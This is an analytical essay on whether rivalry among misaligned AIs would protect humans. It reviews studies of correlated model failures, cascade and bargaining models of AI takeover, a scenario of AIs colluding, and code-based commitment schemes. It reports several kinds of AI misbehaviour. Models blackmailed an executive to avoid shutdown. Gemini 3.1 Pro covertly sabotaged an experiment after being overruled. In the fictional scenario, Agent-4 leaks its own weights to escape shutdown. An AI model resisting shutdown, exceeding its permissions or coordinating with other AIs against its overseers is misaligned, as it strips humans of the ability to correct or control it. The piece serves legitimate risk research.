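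Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether models become more alike as they improve. Accurate models often agree because they are often right: two independent models that each get 90 percent of questions right will both be right on 81 percent. The researchers therefore used a score equal to (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance). A score of 0 means two models are no more alike than independent models of the same accuracy, and 1 means they always agree. They scored 130 models, comparing each only with similarly capable models from other developers, and found that more capable models had higher scores. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and a preliminary analysis suggested that changing the architecture might not be enough to reverse it.

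Research on forecasting and law has found similar patterns. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model.

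These are comparisons between pairs of models or averages over a group, but the risk of losing control of every AI depends on how often all of them fail together. Pairwise comparisons can be misleading about this. Suppose three AIs each have a 50 percent chance of failing. A and B fail independently, and C fails when A and B both fail or both work, and works otherwise. The failures of any two are uncorrelated, yet all three fail together 25 percent of the time, twice the 12.5 percent expected if all three were independent.

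Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 of the problems, or 5.2 percent. A statistical model fitted to the correlation between every pair of models predicted that all of them would fail on only 2.3 percent. Chen attributes the difference to something that affects the whole pool, like the shared flaw in the five-AI example. The 5.2 percent estimate is rough because it depends on only 17 problems, but even the low end of its 95 percent interval, 3.0 percent, is above the prediction.

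The studies show that having many companies doesn't guarantee independent products, but they aren't direct evidence about goals. A model can get a law question wrong because it lacks a fact, whereas a misaligned AI may know all the relevant facts and want something its developers would reject. Still, AIs with the same blind spots might misjudge human defences in the same way, and so decide at the same moment that a grab for power would succeed.

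### Misbehaviour across companies

In a more direct test of behaviour, Anthropic in 2025 put 16 models from several developers into fictional companies as office agents. In one scenario, an agent learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the agent down. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96 percent of runs, and leading models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek did so in at least 79 percent. Fortune (2025) quoted the researchers as saying this consistency pointed to a fundamental risk in AI agents rather than "a quirk of any particular company's approach". Anthropic stressed that it had deliberately limited the models' options to force a choice.

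The pattern has since weakened. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran the blackmail scenario and another about corporate espionage, and found no clear harmful act by models from any of the vendors tested. Developers may have fixed the underlying problem, or newer models may have become good at handling these two well-known scenarios. The paper calls for harder, less public scenarios.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested models from six developers in new scenarios. In one, an agent at an AI company had objected to an experiment that would stop a model from reporting on its own states, and its managers had overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. Kimi K2.6 took covert action once, and ten other models never did in a combined 200 runs. Although covert action was mostly limited to Gemini, defiance was common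 across companies, and in some runs models from all six developers blocked or changed the experiment without permission and admitted it.

Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models on these numbers. They searched for scenarios that produced failures and refined this one mainly on two models, so a low rate in another model may mean only that they hadn't found a version that makes it fail. Gemini 3.1 Pro also mentioned in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. The covert sabotage was a response to one disputed order, and it doesn't show whether the model has any aim that would last beyond the episode.

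A broader test, *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026), found large differences between companies. It put 24 models from nine providers through 904 scenarios involving pressure to lie, manipulate, resist correction and so on. The best model behaved acceptably in 90 percent of them and the worst in 43 percent. Models that did well on one kind of behaviour tended to do well on others, but this correlation is within each model, not between companies. Every model family was weak at resisting deliberate attacks by users. Such an attack could turn even an AI with no independent wish for power against its developers, and an attack that worked on one family might work on another.

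### Whether later training makes AIs different enough

The best objection to this argument is that each company fine-tunes its models in its own way after pretraining, which could make the AIs differ in ways that matter. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) offers some support. It found that the training that turns a raw model into an assistant shifted the values models expressed, in different directions for different models. But in the GPT, Qwen and Llama families, expressed values also became more tightly clustered from one generation to the next.

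The evidence on how similarly AIs perform is mixed. Even on Colombian law, where the 15 models made such similar mistakes, at least one model answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) tracked how far models' responses deviated on 62 tasks. One group of models deviated in nearly the same pattern, with an average correlation of 0.90. The models that deviated least were more uneven from task to task, which suggests that they had particular strengths rather than being uniformly good. How alike AIs seem may therefore depend on which models and tasks researchers choose, and nobody knows which comparison is the best guide to a situation where an AI could seize power.

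However, failures that look different can have the same cause. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) examined programs written by various models. Some programs seemed to have different faults because they failed on different tests, but many of these had the same fault, which showed up differently depending on the input. Other faults were concentrated in a few models. Four models produced 209 of the 254 programs that timed out, and the strongest models produced none.

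To protect humans, fine-tuning would have to remove the shared flaw, not just change an AI's manner. Suppose all five AIs have the flaw before fine-tuning, and each company has an independent 50 percent chance of removing it. All five would then keep it about 3 percent of the time. Since the flaw has a 10 percent chance of arising, the risk that it corrupts all five would fall from 10 percent to about 0.3 percent. This reduction depends on the five repair attempts being independent, but Dung and Mai's comparison suggests that the usual repair methods tend to fail in the same conditions.

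Fine-tuning might also affect whether misaligned AIs share goals. *Utility Engineering* (2025) measured preferences in models of different sizes and found that larger models had more similar preferences, which it tentatively attributes to overlapping pretraining data. If that held for long-term goals, misaligned AIs would have less to fight about, and there would be less reason to expect them to betray one another. But answers to questions about preferences may not reliably predict what an AI would do with real power.

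Even perfect copies of a model might not cooperate. Carlsmith notes that each copy could want power for itself, and compares such copies to clones of a psychopathic egoist. Their selfishness would make it hard for them to form a coalition, but a company that replaced a rogue AI with another copy would get one that was just as selfish.

### How one AI's move can set off others

Correlated misalignment isn't enough for an uncoordinated loss of control, because the AIs also have to act within the same period, which is unlikely if their timing is independent. Suppose all five AIs are misaligned, each will go rogue at a random moment in the next ten years, and humans lose control only if all five do so within the same 12 months. The chance that humans lose control is then 5 × 0.1⁴ − 4 × 0.1⁵, or about 0.05 percent.

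That is a strong reply to the common-cause argument, but it depends on how quickly people can respond. If they needed five years instead of one to repair the damage from each AI, the chance would be about 19 percent. The reply also depends on the AIs timing their attempts independently, which would not hold if a crisis gave many of them an opening at once or if one AI's attempt set off others.

In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter published a simple model of this kind of chain reaction. In his main example, each person in a crowd has a threshold, the number of others who must already be rioting before that person joins. Nobody has to make an agreement or even want the same thing from the riot.

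Suppose ten AIs have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, where an AI's threshold is the number of rogue AIs it must see before it goes rogue too. The AI with threshold 0 goes rogue unprompted. The AI with threshold 1 sees one rogue AI and follows. That makes two, which is enough for the AI with threshold 2, and so on until all ten have gone rogue. But if only one threshold changes, from 1 to 2, the first AI still goes rogue and no others follow, because each of them is waiting for at least two.

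The two groups are almost identical, yet all ten AIs go rogue in one and only one does in the other. A long period in which AIs fail one at a time is therefore weak evidence that a chain reaction couldn't happen, because a small change in one AI could let it spread. A small improvement in one AI could also stop it from spreading.

A threshold needn't reflect any sympathy between AIs. Suppose an AI values its prospects under human control at 0.28, on a scale where taking power is worth 1 and failing is worth 0. Acting alone, it would have a 10 percent chance of taking power. Each other rogue AI keeps human defenders busy and raises that chance by 5 percentage points. Three others would raise it to only 25 percent, but four would raise it to 30 percent, which is enough for the AI to act. Its threshold is therefore four other rogue AIs, even if it hopes they all fail.

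Human reactions can change that threshold. If people responded to the first rogue AI by restricting every AI, and this AI's prospects under human control fell to 0.18, its threshold would drop from 4 to 2. A crackdown could therefore start the chain reaction it was meant to prevent. But if the first attempt led people to tighten security enough to make later attempts less likely to succeed, the AI might never act. Which effect would be stronger is an open question, and the exam results and office scenarios don't help answer it.

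The model also shows that diversity among AIs does not always protect humans. Ten AIs that all had a threshold of 4 would be slightly more inclined to go rogue, on average, than the ten with thresholds from 0 to 9, but none of them would move first. A chain reaction needs a reckless AI to start it and progressively more cautious ones to continue it. Uniform AIs are dangerous in a different way, because a flaw that lowered every threshold to 0 would make them all go rogue at once.

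Real AIs might not see one another's moves, so a covert attempt would not prompt others to act. They might also look further ahead than Granovetter's rioters. An AI with a threshold of 1 could go first because it expected others to follow. This is closer to coordination and brings back some of the problems of trust. The simple chain reaction avoids those problems because each AI responds only to what has already happened.

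If failures do come one at a time, their shared cause could help humans. People who found out why the first AI had gone wrong would know what to look for in the others. But they would have to find the flaw, and repair or switch off the remaining AIs, before the next one acted. They might also have to do this without those AIs' help, since the AIs could have the same flaw.

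## How humans can lose even if the AIs then fight each other

A shared flaw could leave humans facing several misaligned AIs at once. If those AIs had different goals and fought, the war would settle which AI gets the world's resources. Humans would get them back only if they were able to take them. Humans could therefore lose control even if the AIs never formed a lasting coalition, contrary to the second assumption behind the hope that disunity protects humans.

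### Three sequences with the same result

AIs could displace humans together and then fight over the gains. Suppose two AIs, A and B, jointly seize the world's data centres, power grids and weapons in June, and A attacks B in July. Even if humans predicted this betrayal, it comes too late to help them, because they no longer have an army to send into the fight or a court that either AI has to obey. A and B may destroy much of what they took, but an AI will own whatever is left.

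In another scenario, the AIs never cooperate. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors*, an essay on LessWrong, describes several AI factions that are growing stronger relative to humans, each hoping to dominate in the end. Humans still own valuable, lightly guarded resources, such as data centres. The faction that seizes these first gains an edge over the others, but it also starts a war with humans, perhaps before it can win one. A faction that waits will be stronger, but a rival may seize the resources first. Humans are in danger because the AIs need human resources to fight one another.

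This offers some hope, according to the essay, because a faction that fears its rivals may attack too early and lose. Suppose an AI would have a 30 percent chance of success today and a 60 percent chance in a year, but no chance once a rival has moved. It does better to attack today if it thinks a rival is more than 50 percent likely to act within the year. In that case, rivalry has cut its chance of success from 60 percent to 30 percent.

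However, every faction has the same reason to hurry. If five factions attacked in turn, each with an independent 30 percent chance of success, there would be an 83 percent chance that at least one succeeded, which is worse for humans than a single patient AI with a 60 percent chance. Humans would be better off only if they learned quickly. If the first attempt taught them enough to cut each later faction's chance to 10 percent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 54 percent.

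The last possibility is that one AI beats all the others and rules alone. Humans would then depend on that AI being on their side. *The Polarity Problem* describes a thought experiment in which each new advanced AI has a 10 percent chance of sharing human values, and compares how safe humans would be with one AI that had defeated the rest or with many that coexisted. If values have no effect on who wins, a lone winner is aligned 10 percent of the time. A group of 20 would include at least one aligned AI 88 percent of the time if the chances were independent. One aligned AI among 20 might not be able to protect anybody, and the group would be less likely to include one if the AIs shared a flaw. But a fight that left only one AI standing would probably destroy any aligned AI in the group, along with any misaligned AI that still had a use for human help.

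### What would put humans back in charge

A war among AIs would restore human control only if it ruined the AIs and left humans fairly strong. Suppose the AIs hold 90 percent of the world's military strength and humans hold 10 percent. Even if humans lost nothing in the fighting, the AIs would have to lose about 89 percent of their strength for the two sides to be equal. If humans lost half of their strength, the AIs would have to lose about 94 percent of theirs.

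Humans would then have to act together before the surviving AIs recovered. An AI that can copy itself onto any working computer might recover faster than people who have to repair farms and hospitals. People would also need to run power stations and factories without the AIs that had been running them.

The AIs could also stop fighting before they had nearly destroyed each other. In the bargaining model of war, two parties that are destroying what they both want have a reason to settle, and a human recovery that threatened both AIs would give them another. Their earlier distrust might prevent a settlement, but humans would need it to keep doing so until both AIs were nearly destroyed.

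Humans could fare better in some conflicts. Two AIs might wipe out each other's software in a cyberwar that left most of the physical world intact. One side might be aligned and hand power back to humans after winning. Or the war might start early, while humans still held most of the weapons and could defeat whichever AI survived. Each case requires something besides hostility between the AIs, such as an aligned winner or an intact human force.

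### When expected betrayal deters a takeover

The AIs might decide against a joint takeover because they foresee the war that would follow. A short calculation shows how much they would have to fear that war for it to deter them.

Suppose two equally strong AIs are considering a joint attempt, and control of the world is worth 1. Under human rule, each AI holds a share *s* of that prize. The attempt succeeds with probability *q*, and failure leaves both with nothing. To make betrayal as strong a deterrent as possible, suppose too that the AIs are certain to fight if they succeed. The fight destroys a fraction *L* of the prize, and each has an even chance of winning the rest. An AI that cares only about its average payoff joins if

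*q*(1 − *L*)/2 > *s*.

Equivalently, the AIs join if *L* is less than 1 − 2*s*/*q*. If each AI has 5 percent of the prize under human rule and the attempt has a 50 percent chance of success, the threshold is 1 − 0.1/0.5 = 0.8. The later war would have to destroy more than 80 percent of the prize to deter them. If it destroyed half, the attempt would still be worth 0.5 × 0.5/2 = 0.125 to each AI, two and a half times the 0.05 it gets by staying loyal.

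The threshold depends heavily on the starting numbers. Each row below changes one thing in this example.

| Change to the example | Fighting deters if it destroys more than |
|---|---|
| No change | 80% |
| Each AI holds 1% under human rule | 96% |
| Each AI holds 15% under human rule | 40% |
| The attempt has a 20% chance of success | 50% |
| One AI has only a 20% chance of winning the later war | 50% (for that AI) |
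| Both AIs are moderately risk-averse | 20% |

Raising *s* can deter even AIs that trust each other completely. If they expected to split the world peacefully, each would stay loyal for a share of 25 percent. If they expected a war that destroyed half of what they were fighting over, 12.5 percent would be enough. Expecting betrayal therefore halves the share needed in this case, but humans still have to provide that share, and the AIs have to believe that humans will keep providing it. The value of *s* should cover everything an AI could expect from loyalty, including any reward for reporting the plot, reduced to account for the risk that humans will retrain it or shut it down.

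Unequal strength helps in a narrower way. An AI with a 20 percent chance of winning the later war gets 0.5 × 0.2 × (1 − *L*) from joining, which is less than its 0.05 share under human rule if the war destroys more than half the prize. If its chance were 10 percent or lower, it would refuse even if the war did no damage. An expected power shift can also deter an AI that knows it will fall behind. But the example gives both AIs the same share under human rule. If their shares matched their strength, at 2 and 8 percent, the war would again have to destroy more than 80 percent of the prize to deter either one. Inequality deters the weaker AI only if humans give it a larger share than its strength would suggest.

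Risk aversion makes the largest difference in the table. A simple way to represent it is to value an outcome at the square root of its size, so that going from nothing to a small share matters more than going from a large share to everything. Joining gives each AI a 25 percent chance of ending up with 1 − *L*, so the AI compares 0.25 × √(1 − *L*) with √0.05 (about 0.224). It refuses to join if the war would destroy more than 20 percent. If the attempt had only a 40 percent chance of success, the AI would refuse even if the war would destroy nothing.

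But a risk-averse AI also has more reason to avoid the later war by agreeing on a split. If both AIs could rely on an equal division, the attempt would be worth 0.5 × √0.5, or about 0.354, and both would join it. Caution therefore protects humans only if the AIs can't make peace with each other. Some goals also don't make an AI cautious. An AI that needed at least half the world's resources would lose nothing it valued by risking a secure 5 percent.

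*L* depends on what the AIs want. For an AI whose goals concern the Earth over the next few years, a nuclear war could destroy nearly everything it values. An AI that wanted to use the matter of other galaxies might lose almost nothing from the same war if it survived. The possibility that the war destroys both AIs also adds to *L*, but that alone would bring *L* to 80 percent only if it were very likely.

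### Whether weak humans are worth defeating

The same calculation shows that Barnett's claim that AIs would gain little by defeating weak humans holds when humans own little, even if the AIs don't fear betrayal. Suppose two AIs each own 49 percent of the world and humans own the other 2 percent. A joint attempt with a 90 percent chance of success, followed by a peaceful and equal split, would be worth 0.45 to each AI. Each already has 0.49, so both leave humans alone. Now suppose humans are just as easy to defeat but own 90 percent, while the AIs own 5 percent each. The attempt is still worth 0.45 to each AI, which is nine times what it already has.

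People can own a great deal that they can't defend, but Barnett argues as if the weak have little to take. The more property humans keep under the legal system Barnett expects, the more an AI could gain by taking it.

Owning most of the world might not make AIs secure either. A reader of Barnett's outline doubted that a large amount of power could change hands peacefully within a few years. If AIs could own property but had no part in political decisions, and they quickly acquired more than 95 percent of the world's capital, governments might tax it away or seize it. Barnett agreed that this was a real problem, and a better reason for concern than most of the arguments he was answering. If an AI owns 49 percent of the world and has a 50 percent chance of losing it all this way, the expected value of staying loyal is only 0.245, so the joint attempt, at 0.45, looks attractive again.

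Another reply is that weak humans could still build strong AIs. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance each year that people create a new AI able to overthrow the existing ones. Over 50 years, the chance rises to about 64 percent. The existing AIs might therefore want to control all further AI development, even if they had no interest in human land or money. They could do that without killing anyone, but humans would lose control of the technology most likely to shape their future.

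This reply is weaker if the AIs, like humans, can build new rivals. Removing humans would then eliminate only one source of danger, and a system of inspections covering everyone might work better. Barnett's world of law and trade could include such a system, but it is less clear whether humans would have much say in it.

### Conquerors who fought one another

The most common historical example of conquerors who fought among themselves comes from the Spanish invasions of the Americas. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, now at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that a small force can sometimes conquer a much larger society without an overwhelming technological lead. He was astonished that the conquerors managed this while "busy infighting and backstabbing each other", and he expects that AIs could likewise conquer the world while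 competing fiercely.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, against the orders of his superiors in Cuba. The next year, a Spanish force twice as large landed on the coast to arrest him. Cortés left some of his men in Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, marched to the coast, defeated the newcomers and recruited the survivors.

The Aztecs took advantage of the split. The historian Camilla Townsend (2003) recounts in *Burying the White Gods* that they rebelled and drove the Spaniards out of the city, killing between 400 and 600 of them and at least 1,000 of their allies from the city-state of Tlaxcala. This is close to what people hope for when they imagine AIs fighting each other. The defenders still had a capital and an army, and they attacked when their enemies were divided. But seven ships with men and supplies arrived in mid-1520, and three more came early the next year.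 By the end of April 1521, Cortés had about 900 soldiers, including 86 on horseback, and Tenochtitlan fell that summer.

In Peru, the fighting among the conquerors was much worse. Francisco Pizarro invaded in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war in the Inca empire. In 1537, his former partner Diego de Almagro captured a force that Pizarro had sent to relieve besieged Cuzco. Pizarro's brothers defeated Almagro the next year and had him executed. Pizarro was assassinated in 1541, and in 1548 an army loyal to the Spanish crown crushed a revolt led by his brother Gonzalo. Meanwhile Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet ruler, rebelled and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but he never retook the capital.

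The conquerors of Peru fought one another for about a decade, and the Incas did not get their empire back. Many Andean soldiers fought in these wars, but for one Spanish faction or another. *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck, 2024), a review of eight recent histories, also describes a less violent rivalry. In 1534, the conquistador Pedro de Alvarado tried to take the northern part of the Inca empire for himself. He crossed the Andes in the snow with disastrous losses, but Almagro had got there first and founded a city. The two negotiated, and Alvarado went home to Guatemala.

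Historians would object to much of the usual version of this story. Dyck considers it misleading to ask how a small group of Spaniards defeated huge empires, because most of the fighters were not Spanish. By Kokotajlo's own figures, Cortés began the final assault on Tenochtitlan with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors. One of the histories Dyck reviews treats the fall of the city as the climax of a larger war among the peoples of the region, several of whom used the Spaniards for their own ends. This makes the example weaker evidence that a tiny force can conquer a continent. It also suggests that divisions among the defenders mattered more than divisions among the invaders.

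Disease is another complication. According to a summary by the news outlet ICT, Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* attributes the Aztecs' defeat to epidemics, political rivalries around their capital and Spanish steel. Smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520, but *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe* (McCaa, 1995) describes a dispute over how bad that outbreak was, with one historian calling it mild. In the Andes, smallpox arrived before Pizarro's troops (*Demographic Collapse of Native Peoples*, 1993). Townsend points out that epidemics weakened the Spaniards' allies as well as the Aztecs, and gives more weight to technology, especially the ships that kept bringing reinforcements. She thinks this technological advantage also kept the allies loyal. Several historians in Dyck's review think earlier writers overstated the importance of both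 technology and disease.

Kokotajlo at first responded to criticism about disease by limiting his claim to times of chaos and disruption, but he withdrew the limit after reading three history books. His third example supports the broader claim, since Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and 1513 without help from plague or civil war. Afonso also had to deal with Portuguese traitors, and he captured Malacca against a rival's orders. But he wanted ports rather than whole empires, so his success is a less exact parallel for a takeover.

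Whether the conquistadors succeeded also depends on what counts as success. Restall lists the completed conquest as a myth because resistance went on long after the famous battles. A commenter on Kokotajlo's talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* said that the Spaniards initially left many local rulers in place and took a very long time to establish direct control. Some peoples, such as the Tlaxcalans, did better than others under Spanish rule. Although the conquerors' infighting didn't restore the old empires, not everyone lost all power immediately after defeat.

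The comparison with AI is loose in several ways that favour humans. The Spaniards could draw on ships and soldiers from beyond the Aztecs' reach, whereas AIs run on hardware that people built and can, at least initially, switch off. If the first AI to rebel had no refuge, a defeat like the one the Spaniards suffered in Tenochtitlan might be final. People have also been discussing the danger from AI for years, while the Aztecs had little warning that the Spaniards existed.

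A defeated AI could leave copies of itself all over the world, which might serve the same purpose as Cortés's reinforcements. The conquistadors shared a king, a religion and a legal system, and in Peru the crown eventually imposed order. Misaligned AIs might have no such authority above them, so their wars could do more damage. That would deter some plots, but it could also leave less for humans to recover. Kokotajlo says the cases prove nothing about AI, but they do show that conquerors can fight one another, sometimes for years, without the people they conquered regaining control.

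### A scenario in which rival AIs make a deal

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes in more detail how AIs with different goals might behave. It is a story about one possible future, and its author and colleagues chose the events and numbers in it. The story is useful because it has to include a reason for two misaligned AIs to work together.

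In the story, the leading American company finds signs that its AI, Agent-4, is misaligned. Agent-4 expects to be shut down, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. China's leading AI company then gives the copy to its own best AI, Deep-1, which is also misaligned. Each AI would do best to cooperate until it could seize power alone, and then betray the other. To prevent this, they mix hundreds of thousands of copies of both AIs throughout the Chinese company's operations, so that neither can manage without the other. Neither AI ever becomes strong enough to win alone, so the betrayal never happens.

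The United States shuts Agent-4 down and puts its resources behind Elara-3, an aligned AI from another company. Agent-4 then leaks its own weights, and more than a dozen governments start using it because they fear American dominance. It gains access to many of their weapons, while Deep-1's successor, Deep-2, does the same in China. Even so, the two AIs put their chance of taking over at only 10 percent. They also expect to fall behind soon, because the United States has far more computing power and is using it to improve Elara-3.

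With odds that poor, the deterrence condition would keep most pairs of AIs from attacking. At a 10 percent chance of success, a takeover would be worth at most 5 percent of the prize to each of two equal partners, even if they never fought each other. But Agent-4 and Deep-2 can threaten an attack without carrying it out. They offer to leave the Earth alone in return for most of the rest of the universe. Elara-3 and the White House accept a deal that gives Deep-2 half of space, Agent-4 a quarter, and the United States and its allies the remaining quarter.

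That is a remarkably large concession to two AIs that would probably lose a war. In the bargaining model, a side that expects to win 90 percent of the time should give up 75 percent of the prize only if it expects the harm it would suffer from fighting to be worth at least 65 percent of the prize. In the story, Elara-3 concedes this much because it cares about the people who would die and, like the humans it represents, would rather accept a small share than risk losing everything. The misaligned AIs care less about those deaths and are more willing to take that risk. Humans could therefore lose most of the future to AIs they would probably have defeated.

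To enforce the deal, the three AIs design a successor agent, Consensus-1, to run on most of the world's AI chips. Until those chips are ready, governments shut down about 90 percent of the computing power used for AI and watch one another closely. Most believe they have signed only an arms control treaty. The governments that sheltered Agent-4 learn too late that it gave them up as part of the deal.

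Humans keep the Earth largely because Elara-3 is aligned. The author thinks having more companies makes it more likely that at least one gets alignment right, but admits to being more optimistic about this than the rest of the team. If a shared flaw had misaligned Elara-3 as well, the three AIs could have made the same kind of deal without giving humans a share. According to the story, an aligned AI can tell the truth and win human support, but a misaligned one can break the law and exploit any attack that is easier to launch than to stop, while its opponent waits for permission to act.

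Kokotajlo finds the upheaval and the treaty a bit too fast and too optimistic, though he says similar things often happen in the group's role-playing exercises. He thinks the United States might instead have kept racing and won, or a third world war might have broken out. The author thinks the deal could plausibly collapse, and chose the version where it holds largely because that was easier to model. In the other version, Agent-4 and Deep-2 attempt their takeover anyway, and a world war follows.

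## Whether the causes of war between states carry over to AIs

The misaligned AIs in that story reach their deals in ways that no government can, such as mixing their copies together and helping to design a new AI that enforces a treaty. Software might be able to show a rival exactly how it makes decisions, copy itself, and build its own replacement to an agreed design, none of which a state can do. This casts doubt on the third assumption behind the hope that disunity protects humans, which is that expected betrayal and shifting power will block a coalition of AIs as they block deals between states.

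### Promises written in code

In the earlier example of a power shift over two periods, A attacks because it can't rely on B's promises once B is stronger. If B could bind itself to accept 0.2 in both periods, A would get 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 from peace instead of 1.5 from war, and B would get 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 instead of 0.3. A would no longer have a reason to attack, even though B would still become much stronger and the two AIs' attitudes toward each other would be unchanged.

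A binding promise would also solve the problem of prizes that are hard to split. Two AIs could draw lots for the whole prize after binding themselves to accept the result, so the loser would be unable to fight over it.

In the power-shift example, it is enough for B to bind itself. But *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that in a prisoner's dilemma, no one-sided promise leads both sides to cooperate. A party that promises to cooperate whatever happens only makes itself easy to exploit. Each side needs a conditional commitment, a promise to cooperate only if the other side has made a matching promise. Legal contracts work this way, as *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* points out, but they usually depend on courts, which two AIs that had overthrown humans would not have.

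Computer programs may not need an outside enforcer to cooperate. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz 2004) considers players who each submit a program that can read the other player's program before acting. Suppose each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. Both players submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Both then get 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. This is a program equilibrium, a set of programs in which no player can do better by replacing its own. The programs cooperate even if the players meet only once.

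The two AIs could use the same method. Each would run a program that divides the prize 0.8 to 0.2 in both periods if the other program is identical, and fights immediately if it isn't. A would reduce its own payoff from 1.6 to 1.5 by replacing its program, and B would reduce its own from 0.4 to 0.3.

Tennenholtz proved that a program equilibrium can produce any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure if all the others tried to minimize its payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation and mutual betrayal both meet this condition, so the theorem shows that programs can maintain peace but doesn't guarantee that they will.

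Peace that depends on matching texts is also fragile. If one programmer adds a space or renames a variable, two otherwise identical programs betray each other. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle" and study programs that run one another instead of comparing texts. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, describe an earlier design of this kind by Caspar Oesterheld. With a small probability, say 1 percent, the program cooperates. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move.

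When two of these programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on. After about 100 levels on average, one of the simulations reaches the 1 percent case and cooperates, so every level above it cooperates too. A program that always defects against one of them gets 5 points 1 percent of the time and 1 point otherwise, for an average of 1.04, when it could have had 3 by cooperating. The two programs can cooperate this way even if their code is different.

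All this assumes that the program an AI shows is the one it runs. In Tennenholtz's game, a shared computer runs whatever the players submit, but two AIs in separate data centres have no such computer. One could show the other a harmless program and run a different one, or change its program after the other had read it. *Conditional Recall* (2025) lists incomplete inspection and later changes among the weaknesses of commitment by code, and DiGiovanni and Clifton also identify the need to prove that the shared code is in control as an obstacle. Hardware that both AIs could monitor might solve the problem, but they would have to build it while still unable to trust each other's programs.

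An AI may find it easier to give up a capability than to prove its intentions. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies commitments that others can check afterwards, including "disarming", where a player gives up particular actions. In the power-shift example, A attacks only if its chance of winning later would fall below 0.4. B could therefore prevent an attack by limiting its own growth enough to keep A's chance from falling below that level, even without promising how to divide the second prize. A might find it easier to count B's chips than to understand B's goals. But this would work only if B couldn't rearm quickly, since nobody would be there to punish it for doing so.

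### A successor that both AIs build

The AIs could also build a successor agent whose goal is to carry out their treaty, an arrangement Clifton calls a "value handshake". If they transfer all their resources to it, B's future strength no longer threatens A, because B controls nothing that could grow.

If two AIs assemble a successor together on a computer they both control, each can see what goes into it. The successor might therefore be easier to verify than a finished program that one AI presents to the other, which could be a fake.

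They would still have to specify its goal carefully. Suppose A and B tell the successor to maximise 0.8 times A's share plus 0.2 times B's share. It will give everything to A, because each unit counts four times as much there. To get its 20 percent, B could insist on a fixed division, or they could give the successor a goal with diminishing returns. If it maximises 0.8 × ln *x* + 0.2 × ln(1 − *x*), where *x* is A's share, it will choose *x* = 0.8. When the AIs want different things, the successor may be able to give each of them more of what it wants than an equal split of everything would, as with the division between Earth and space in the AI Futures Project's story.

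The transfer is risky, because whichever AI hands over its resources first is vulnerable to the other. The AIs could take turns transferring 1 percent of their chips, so that cheating at any step would gain only a small advantage. This resembles Fearon's later model, in which small concessions never lead to war. But a gradual transfer works only if each AI knows what the other owns. An AI that had secretly kept a fifth of its chips could go through every step and then attack the successor.

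The successor must also have the goal its makers agreed on. People can't yet guarantee this when they build AIs, which is how misaligned AIs could arise. Two AIs that built a successor with today's training methods would face the same difficulty. To rely on such a deal, they would need to be better at alignment than the humans who made them.

### Proving strength without revealing secrets

An AI that has found a way into a rival's servers can't easily prove it, because the proof would let the rival fix the flaw. Clifton suggests that AIs could get around this by having copies of themselves inspect one another and send back only the information needed for a bargain.

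DiGiovanni and Clifton analyse a similar situation in which two countries, A and B, are on the verge of war. A offers B a share of some territory but doesn't know whether B's army is strong or weak. B also has a weak point in one of two places. If B lets inspectors assess its army, they will find the weak point too.

An example with invented numbers shows why B might refuse to admit the inspectors. Suppose a strong B would win a war 60 percent of the time, and fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. War is then worth 0.5 to B and 0.3 to A, so both would do better if B got 0.6 and A got 0.4. But A thinks B is probably weak and offers it much less. B could prove its strength by admitting the inspectors, but if A then attacked the weak point, B would lose 0.2 and be left with 0.4. That is less than the 0.5 it expects from war, so B keeps the inspectors out and fights.

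DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is conditional disclosure, in which B's program reveals its private information only if A's program is committed to the agreed division and to not exploiting the weak point. Each program can read the other's commitments before revealing anything. B gets its 0.6, and A avoids a war it would have entered by mistake.

Their theorem generalises this. If the parties can make conditional commitments and conditional disclosures, they can reach any achievable outcome in which each party, given what it knows about itself, expects to do at least as well as it could if the others combined to punish it. This includes every such outcome in which no party could do better without another doing worse. If AIs met the theorem's conditions, private information would no longer force them to fight.

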